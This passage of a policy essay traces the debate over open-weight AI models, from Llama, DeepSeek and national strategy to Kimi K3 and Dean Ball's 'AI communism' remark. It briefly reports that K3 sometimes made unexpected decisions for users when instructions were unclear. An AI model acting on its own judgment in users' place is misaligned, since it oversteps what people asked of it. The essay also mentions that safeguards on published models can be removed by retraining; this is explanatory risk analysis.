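Bostrom also listed benefits of openness. It makes a small group less likely to control advanced AI. Musk said he founded OpenAI for this reason, to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Outside researchers may also notice dangers that a laboratory's own staff prefer to overlook. Bostrom was less convinced that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same published code could share the same flaw.

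Bostrom tentatively concluded that sharing safety methods is good, but that sharing code and science could be dangerous in the final stages. A laboratory could start out open and close later, as Sutskever had proposed. But Bostrom pointed out that this undermines a main reason for openness, because if a company can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness does not guarantee that others will share in the benefits later. Not all safety researchers shared Bostrom's emphasis. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people justifiably feared concentrating the power to build such systems in a few hands.

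Publishing weights goes further than publishing the ideas and code Bostrom wrote about, because it also spares rivals the cost of training. But a company can keep its lead by publishing only its older models. The crowded race Bostrom described has largely arrived, since by July 2026 Moonshot was giving away a model close to the best American ones. How much openness contributed to this is less clear, because Chinese companies also had money and skilled researchers.

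### Thiel calls AI communist

Peter Thiel, an investor who had helped fund OpenAI, used the word "communist" about AI eight years before OpenAI's strategist did, but meant almost the opposite. In a debate at Stanford University on 31 January 2018, he said that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). The technology site CTOvision quoted his preceding sentence: "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing." In a later talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he again called AI communist "because it's centralized".

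Thiel was thinking of central control, and Stanford News connected his remark with the large-scale collection of personal data. Ballmer had called Linux communist because it was free. In 2026 Dean Ball applied the word to a world of downloadable models, which nobody controls centrally. By Thiel's reasoning, a closed model on one company's servers would be more communist than a downloadable one. In an older and friendlier use of the word, the sociologist Robert Merton, whom Bostrom cites, described a "communist norm" in science, meaning that discoveries belong to the whole community.

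Thiel's description still fits the training of frontier models, which requires enormous data centres. It fits their use less well, because several companies now sell access to the same Kimi weights.

### How Llama spread

In February 2023 Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use the models commercially. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back.

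Programmers quickly found uses for the LLaMA models. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. A group at Stanford spent less than $600 to build Alpaca, a model that followed instructions, by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was an early case of distillation, and it showed how cheaply a group could adapt a model that someone else had paid to train.

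After the leak, Meta made it a policy to release its model weights. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use, but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission. The Open Source Initiative objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted how people could use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*. Other developers followed Meta, and Lambert lists the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek among those that released important open-weight models by mid-2024. Mistral soon changed its approach for its best work and kept Mistral Large closed in early 2024.

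### Zuckerberg's business case

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It appeared with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Zuckerberg began by describing how Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix, and predicted that AI would develop similarly.

The commercial argument started from Meta's dependence on other companies. According to a passage that Siegler quotes, Meta needed the best technology for its products and did not want to be locked into a competitor's. Zuckerberg had already experienced this with Apple, whose rules and fees limited what Meta could offer on the iPhone. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* includes his complaint that Meta could build much better services if competitors could not constrain it.

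Zuckerberg then explained that Meta could afford to give Llama away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta earned its money from advertising, so it had little to lose if other hosts undercut it, and it gained if outsiders improved Llama or made it cheaper to run. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the cost of training a model at about $100 million. As an illustration, if Meta spent $5 billion a year on running models and outside improvements saved it 4%, it would save $200 million a year, twice that cost. A very large user of AI might therefore pay to train a model and then publish it.

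Zuckerberg also claimed that open models would benefit the public by ensuring "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*). On China, he wrote that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" (quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering). If foreign governments could steal closed models anyway, secrecy would mainly keep those models from universities and small businesses.

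The business case convincingly explains Meta's interests in 2024, and it resembles IBM's reasons for backing Linux. But it gave outsiders no guarantee, because those interests could change. Meta has wavered since. In August 2026 it promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert notes that Meta's new licence sets the same $20 million threshold for resellers as Kimi K3's. Meta had less reason to restrict resellers when it wasn't interested in selling access itself.

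### Irreversible release and marginal risk

The Llama leak brought politicians into the argument. In June 2023 two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the model's dangers before distributing it.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the case for caution that September in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open source had been good for most software and most AI so far, but thought some future models might be too dangerous to publish. A developer can release a closed model later but cannot take back a published one. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards with a little further training. Openness helps secure ordinary software because outsiders find flaws and the developer fixes them. This works less well for models, because their flaws are harder to fix and criminals have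 no reason to install the corrected version.

Waiting is therefore valuable when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, but researchers and small companies must do without the model in the meantime. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the greater danger was closed systems that would soon control what everyone reads, according to a quotation collected by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

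Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues answered in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, which much of the debate had not measured. A model that can write a phishing email adds little risk if criminals can already write one themselves or use a closed model, and if spam filters stop the message whoever wrote it. To estimate marginal risk, they proposed identifying a specific threat, then assessing how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider whether new defences could cope, and state the remaining assumptions.

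They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence was too thin to show how much risk open models add. In their own examples, open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, but a good deal when used to make fake sexual images of real people, where defences were poor. The cyberattacks of 2026 have cast doubt on their judgement about software flaws.

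The method can also miss gradual increases in risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raised a risk by 5%, the total increase would be 63% without any single release looking dangerous.

In March 2024, OpenAI took a middle position in its response to a request for comments on open weights from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. OpenAI (2024) wrote that American AI should include both open and closed models. It had recently worked with Microsoft to stop hackers linked to foreign governments from using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. It wanted developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, including what a malicious user could achieve by retraining them, but wanted smaller models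 to be exempt. Because it expected frontier abilities to spread eventually anyway, OpenAI also recommended strengthening society's defences, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models.

At that time OpenAI had found that GPT-4 posed "no significant marginal risk" in helping people create biological threats. It no longer makes that finding for its strongest models, and since July 2025 it has applied its safeguards for high biological risk to some of them. The two sides have also moved closer on method. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

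### The Manhattan Project, a federal report and a veto

The venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen had the same argument, less carefully, on the social network X in March 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI. Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, defended the company. Andreessen, whose firm had invested in Mistral, accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and argued that AI mattered even more for national security.

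Andreessen accepted the comparison for the sake of argument. If AI were like the bomb, he reasoned, its laboratories would have wartime security, with strict vetting and constant surveillance of staff. They had nothing of the kind, so he assumed that China was already stealing what it wanted. This is a stronger form of Zuckerberg's thumb-drive argument. It is a good objection to secrecy without security, but publication spreads a model further than theft by one government would, because everyone gets it, including criminals who could never have broken into a laboratory. Both men also assumed that the United States had the secrets and China wanted them. By 2026, Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open-weight models, and Americans were debating whether to use them.

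The telecommunications agency's July 2024 report adopted the idea of marginal risk and concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew. The question was open again two years later, when Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed their letter against "premature restrictions".

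California came closer to binding rules when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut their models down. Supporters of open models objected that no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers, and that few would publish weights if they might be liable for what strangers did with them. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it so that the shutdown rule covered only models still under the developer's control. Meta still opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, while Musk supported it.

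Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous in some uses, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed.

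## 2025: DeepSeek makes open models a matter of national strategy

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. It made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors could not see a business model, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025.

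In late December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a mixture-of-experts model that activates 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model, called a reasoning model, with o1 the previous September, and R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and described its methods in unusual detail, but, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out, it did not release the training data, so R1 is an open-weight model.

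DeepSeek's main training method needed no human-written solutions. The company gave V3 problems whose answers a program could check, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. The program gave each answer a reward *r* and scored it against the group as *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

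*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only in this way, improved its score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further training to produce R1. The company also used about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1-style reasoning, to train six smaller models, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. Other researchers quickly took up the method. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

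### What the $5.6 million paid for

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek calculated the cost as $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs and data. In September 2025 the company disclosed that R1 had taken another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million.

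That sum also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That many chips could supply 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run would use less than 1% of that. These are outsiders' estimates, and many of the chips were a type less suited to training.

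The final run was still cheap. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, about 11 times as many hours as V3 took, and the model performed no better than V3. The saving against closed models is harder to establish. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because Anthropic had spent only a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given ability normally falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the American models, which he thought might account for another factor of two, so a model like V3 ought to cost about an eighth as much as its American rivals from a year earlier. He concluded that DeepSeek was at best on the existing trend,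 and that the real news was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost. Amodei runs a competitor and gave no exact figure for Sonnet, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison.

Some OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had made another saving by training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though the web pages used to train V3 would have included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed to copy.

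### Why Nvidia's shares fell

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then, according to NBC DFW. Shares in power companies that investors expected to supply data centres also fell. Constellation Energy lost 20% and Vistra more than a quarter (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

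Share prices had reflected investors' assumption that better AI would require ever more chips and electricity. If a small company could match OpenAI with a $6 million training run, the industry might need far less of both. Free model weights also threatened the profits of the American laboratories that were ordering the chips.

However, the $5.576 million figure had been public for a month. The shares fell only after R1 came out and DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, so sudden attention probably mattered as much as new information. Amodei suspected that R1 became popular because users could read its reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed them only o1's final answer.

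He also called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", since companies usually put what they save into training a better model. More efficient inference can also increase demand for chips. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing power but people ask for 20 times as many answers, demand doubles. Patel and colleagues reported within days that demand for DeepSeek's models was pushing up prices for Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia later campaigned against restricting open models, as one would expect, since people need chips to run them.

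### From helping China to beating China

Many American critics of open weights had argued that releasing them helped China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. DeepSeek complicated this argument, because a Chinese company was now giving Americans a strong model.

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut ties between American and Chinese AI in both directions. Hawley had questioned Meta about the Llama leak in 2023. He said in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that money and data that went into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". "Communist" in the title refers to China's ruling party, not to the view that software should be free.

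The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also forbid Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies or universities, with fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals. Someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, called the bill "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue". Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would damage the American lead it was supposed to protect.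 The export ban might also have covered American open-weight models, since people in China can download anything a developer releases publicly.

The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's success "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. The comparison implied that the United States should respond by competing. Andreessen had argued in 2024 that secrecy was not keeping American AI from China. His supporters could now add that developers around the world would build on Chinese models if American companies kept their best ones closed.

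### The American case

President Trump's administration adopted much of this argument in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the practical benefits of open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, businesses and government agencies can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics can run experiments that require access to the weights. The administration then argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values".

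The proposed measures were modest. Officials would encourage a market in which universities and start-ups could buy computing power without long contracts, expand a public programme that gives researchers access to it, and help small businesses adopt open models. Developers would remain free to keep their models closed, and the passage included no commitment to fund the training of an open frontier model. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), even this support was unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

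OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has about 117 billion weights and can run on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller can run on a well-equipped laptop. Sam Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Before the release, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, a test much like one it had recommended in 2024. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI could support the national effort without endangering its main business because it kept its stronger models closed.

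In the same month, Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). He argued that the United States needed laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 of the newest chips. Researchers study and adapt the best models they can download, so if those are Chinese, American universities and start-ups build on Chinese work. Lambert wanted models to be much more open than OpenAI's, with their training data released too.

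The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the broadest version of the case in April 2026 with *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), which distinguishes between the models people use and the models developers build on. A company that supplies the second kind can influence which tools others write and what values later systems inherit, even if it earns nothing from the weights. Ramaswamy and Perault want government agencies to publish more of their own code, provide shared computing power for researchers, and consider open models when buying software. Their firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheap models to build on, although this does not make the argument wrong.

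The argument depends on how hard it is to change models. Developers adapt a model to their data, write software around it and learn its weaknesses, which makes switching harder. But many of them moved from Llama to Chinese models within about two years, and according to Ramaswamy and Perault, 80% of developers using open-source tools now use Chinese ones. They could presumably move again if a better American model appeared. That makes China's lead less alarming, but it also means an American lead would be worth less than its supporters hope.

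Users can also change an open model's values. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. But a user has to notice a bias before correcting it, and most people use a model without modifying it.

### The case against

Opponents point out that a published American model reaches Chinese laboratories at the same time as everyone else. DeepSeek did benefit from Llama, though it used Llama only for two of the smaller models and built R1 on V3. Amodei hoped that strict export controls on chips would leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI, at least for a while. If an American company published such a model, China would get it without training one, although it would still need chips to run it at scale.

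People also disagreed about whether those controls worked. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and that the controls were not the main reason for its inventions. DeepSeek's engineering suggests that the controls had some influence. Its H800 chips calculate as fast as the unrestricted H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek put much of its effort into hiding the resulting delays. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

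Another objection is that controlling the technology matters more than winning the race. *Rethinking the AI Race*, an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, compares open-source AI to "a Ferrari engine with no brakes" because nobody fully understands how large models reach their answers. Closed models are no easier to explain, so this is a reason for caution about all large models. It is a stronger reason for open weights only because the developer cannot withdraw them when something goes wrong. The piece also contrasts Llama with Linux, saying that Linux had no large technology company behind it, but IBM, Intel and other firms paid for most of the kernel's development.

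### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Lambert, who has visited several Chinese labs, thinks most of them want to build the best model they can, just as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he says they originally decided to publish their models because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. DeepSeek was little known until it published R1, which made it famous within a week. Publishing also lets foreign customers who are reluctant to send data to China run the models on their own machines.

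Another reason to publish weights is a shortage of chips for serving customers, which Moonshot faced with K3. A shortage does not explain why DeepSeek began publishing weights, because it did so long before it had many customers.

A company that is catching up also has less to lose by releasing its model openly. Customers who want the best closed model will buy it from the leader, so the second-best may earn little if it is closed but can attract a great many users if it is free. Following is also cheaper than inventing, as Lambert notes, so the company has less spending to recover. If this were the whole explanation, companies should become less open as they approach the frontier. Moonshot did tighten its licence with K3, but it still published the weights. Alibaba became more open, selling access to its largest models through its cloud business for years before announcing in July 2026 that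 it would publish one.

In the same 2024 interview, Liang gave reasons of principle for open source. He described it as more a matter of culture than of business, and said that publishing earned a company respect and gave its engineers a sense of achievement. He also thought secrecy could protect a lead only briefly. DeepSeek was well placed to act on these beliefs because High-Flyer funded it, and Patel and colleagues believed it was selling answers at cost. A company that answers to outside investors has less freedom to act this way, so Liang's convictions are weak evidence about the motives of Moonshot or Alibaba.

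Some observers point instead to manufacturing. China makes cars, phones and robots, which become more attractive when they contain capable AI. The same logic led IBM to back Linux, but here it applies to a whole economy. It gives the government and hardware companies a good reason to welcome open models, but it gives DeepSeek much less reason to pay to develop one, because DeepSeek does not make cars or phones. The argument suits Alibaba and Huawei better because they sell cloud computing.

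### A state plan or company decisions

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues in *Open Source* (2026) that China has embraced openness as a strategic instrument. Its evidence is that Chinese models have spread widely and that Huawei offers DeepSeek with its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. But openness can have strategic effects even if the state didn't plan it. Evidence of planning would include state orders or funding for open weights from before the companies started publishing them, or signs that the companies were following a common rule.

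Most of the public evidence suggests that Chinese companies decided for themselves whether to release open models. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Companies have chosen licences ranging from MIT to K3's, which has revenue limits, and Alibaba long kept its strongest models closed. Interconnects reports very little Chinese policy on open-source AI for most of this period. Chinese companies had been publishing weights for years when Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in July 2026, and Lambert knew of no senior leader who had discussed it publicly before then.

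The government did take an interest, though. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 encouraged open-source communities, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the day DeepSeek released R1. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a thriving open-source ecosystem as part of a plan to spread AI through the economy. None of this shows that officials told DeepSeek to publish, but private instructions would leave little public trace. Chinese companies also need at least the government's tolerance, and Lambert expects it to step in if it finds a serious risk. Most likely, companies chose to publish for their own reasons and the state later adopted the result. The distinction may matter less in future, because a company that closed its models would now be going against a policy that Xi has endorsed.

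### Why other countries want models they can run themselves

Few governments outside the United States and China can afford to train a frontier model, and many do not want public services to depend on a foreign company's API, partly because that company's government could order it to cut a country off. A ministry that has downloaded the weights avoids that risk, keeps citizens' data on its own machines, and can train the model further in a language the developer neglected.

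Ukraine has chosen this approach. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute paper that the country is building its national language model on Google's Gemma "because sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Ukraine benefits from Google's training and controls what it adds, but that control depends on Gemma's licence, which was stricter before Gemma 4.

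The institute advises these countries, which it calls middle powers, against training national models from scratch, because such models soon fall behind. It recommends spending the money instead on people who can adapt existing models, on good national datasets, and on tests of whether a model works in a particular setting, such as a hospital. These remain useful when a better model comes out, whichever country it comes from.

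The rivalry between the United States and China gives middle powers more models to choose from, but each side hopes to gain from the choice. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called American support for open models a surprise and a possible opportunity for countries such as the United Kingdom. The Tony Blair Institute warns that a country that adopts a free model may become tied to the cloud service, chips and technical standards that come with it. Downloading DeepSeek's weights does not create this dependence, because a government can run them on any suitable machines, but buying them as part of a Huawei cloud contract may. In either case, few countries can avoid relying on foreign chips.

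## July 2026: Kimi K3 and the phrase "AI communism"

### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, the day before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model, although it is only open-weight. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, handles text and images, and can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels. According to Moonshot's technical report, it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 104 billion weights for each token, including those in 16 of its 896 experts.

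K3 came close to the best American models, but Moonshot conceded in its launch announcement that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Exact comparisons are difficult because the company ran some tests in its own coding software and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards. But outside testers reached much the same result, and Interconnects reported that K3 ranked second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and third on one from Artificial Analysis. K3 did best at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. In blind tests run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred its front-end work to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

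Moonshot also acknowledged that K3 sometimes made unexpected decisions for users when instructions were unclear, and that it had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol.

K3's timing surprised people more than its ranking did. Many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this strong for another six months, according to Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. On the Friday, shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC fell 7%, despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit that it had just reported. SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia had lost only 1.2% by early afternoon in New York, compared with 17% after DeepSeek's R1. Chip shares were already falling before the launch, so K3 explains only part of these losses. Z.ai, a Chinese company that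 publishes its own models, fell almost 30%, which suggests that some investors were worried about competition from Moonshot rather than open models in general.

Within 48 hours, requests had brought Moonshot's machines close to their limit. TechNode reported that the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on Sunday 19 July and reserved its computing power for existing subscribers. "Our GPUs are feeling it", Moonshot wrote in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*. Programmers could still buy access through the API.

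Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. Anyone could download K3, but few people had the hardware to run it well. Moonshot recommended at least 64 chips with fast connections between them.

### What Ball wrote

Dean W. Ball posted his response on X on Friday 17 July, ten days before the weights came out. A month earlier, he had announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He had previously been a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Biography*, Ball describes himself as the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the 2025 document that credited open models with "geostrategic value". Three White House officials later told the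 New York Post that he had exaggerated his role, according to SmarterX, a company that trains businesses to use AI.

The post, a numbered list of observations, began with praise. Ball wrote that K3 was "a very good model" and that distillation could not explain away its performance. In coding sessions, he found it about as good as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which ended on 31 March. That implies a lag of at least three and a half months. On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimated the lag at three to five months. As someone at OpenAI, Ball had a commercial reason to play down K3, so his praise is fairly good evidence that the model was strong. Six days after Ball's post, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026) reported a harsher view from the White House.

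Ball also argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), his reason was that open weights discourage investment in developing frontier models. Ball said it continually surprised him that many accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, support open weights.

A price cut can reduce the money available for training by a much larger percentage. Suppose a closed developer earns $10 billion a year and spends $5 billion on inference, which leaves $5 billion for research and new models. If competition from open models forces it to cut its prices by 30% and it sells the same number of answers, its revenue falls to $7 billion. That leaves $2 billion for research and new models, 60% less than before. The loss would be smaller if lower prices attracted more customers.

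Ball's fourth point was that "one probable outcome" of a world dominated by open-weight models was "full AI communism", a future he called "a dystopian hellscape", as Scientific American reported. He meant that AI would be a "public good" instead of a market product, and that the state would ultimately provide it as "digital public infrastructure". He said that this was "precisely what China proposes", and that every advocate of open weights he had met eventually conceded that things would end this way.

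Ball also discussed how the US government might discourage American companies from using Chinese models by making their use legally risky. SmarterX describes this as advice to the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked whether Ball was confessing to a strategy of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to protect one's own company from competitors.

In a follow-up post, Ball said that he had been forecasting government discouragement of Chinese models, not recommending it. The forecast was plausible at the time, since the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a list in 2025, according to an Axios report quoted by Interconnects. The listing would in effect have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. But that distinction may matter less to a company choosing a model. If a former White House adviser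 predicts trouble for users of Chinese models, a cautious legal department may avoid the models whether or not he favours such discouragement.

The follow-up also narrowed "decelerationist" to a claim about capex, the money companies spend on data centres and chips. This is a much weaker claim. Spending on data centres could slow while more businesses adopt AI, because cheap models are easier to adopt. Capabilities could also keep improving if developers get more from the chips they have. Moonshot says that K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability.

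OpenAI stated its own position, though Ball's job made it easy to read his post as company policy. A spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI has also said that Ball's role is research, not lobbying. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, doubted that Ball would last long at OpenAI after the White House officials complained about him. Ball was still in the job in late October, when The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported on a lecture he gave.

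### Four claims in one phrase

"AI communism" can mean that models stop being sold in a market, that the state pays to train them, that the state provides the service, or that the outcome serves China's Communist Party. Any one of these could be true without the others.

When Ball contrasted a public good with a market product, he asserted that AI would leave the market. But companies can still sell answers from a model whose weights are free, and Willison found providers charging for K3. Ball's claim would come true only if a free or public service also displaced most of those sales.

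He did not explicitly say that the state would pay for training, but his prediction more or less requires it, since a government that ultimately provides AI has to get its models from somewhere. The standard economic argument for state funding is that private companies tend to supply too little of a public good because they cannot charge everyone who benefits, so governments often pay for it. Whether this applies to published weights depends on whether companies have other reasons to train models and give them away. Moonshot, whose backers include the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan and the venture capital firm HSG, was reportedly considering a stock market listing in Hong Kong. A state can also pay for training without running a service, as France did when it provided the computer for BLOOM.

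Ball was most explicit about the state providing the service. Governments usually use the term "digital public infrastructure" for shared systems such as digital identity and payment networks. India, which is not a communist country, has built both. A government can offer an AI service without paying for the underlying model, as Ukraine could with the national model it is building on Google's Gemma. It can also leave private competition in place, just as public libraries exist alongside bookshops. A public AI service would amount to "full" communism only if it also replaced the private ones.

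The claim about the Communist Party comes mostly from the word "communism". Ball wrote that China proposes this future, not that the Party would gain from it. Even Ball's statement goes further than the best-known Chinese speech of that week. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference on 17 July that countries should "encourage open source, openness, cooperation, and sharing", according to Gordon's report. Scientific American also quotes him on preventing "new historical injustice in AI". In these remarks Xi supported wide access to AI, but he did not say that governments should replace companies in supplying it.

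The Party could benefit even if none of Ball's other three predictions came true. If a Chinese company sold a closed model worldwide and trained it to avoid subjects that Beijing censors, the Party would gain influence through an ordinary market. The other three predictions could also come true with little benefit to the Party, for example if the American government trained a free model and ran it as a public service that drove out private ones.

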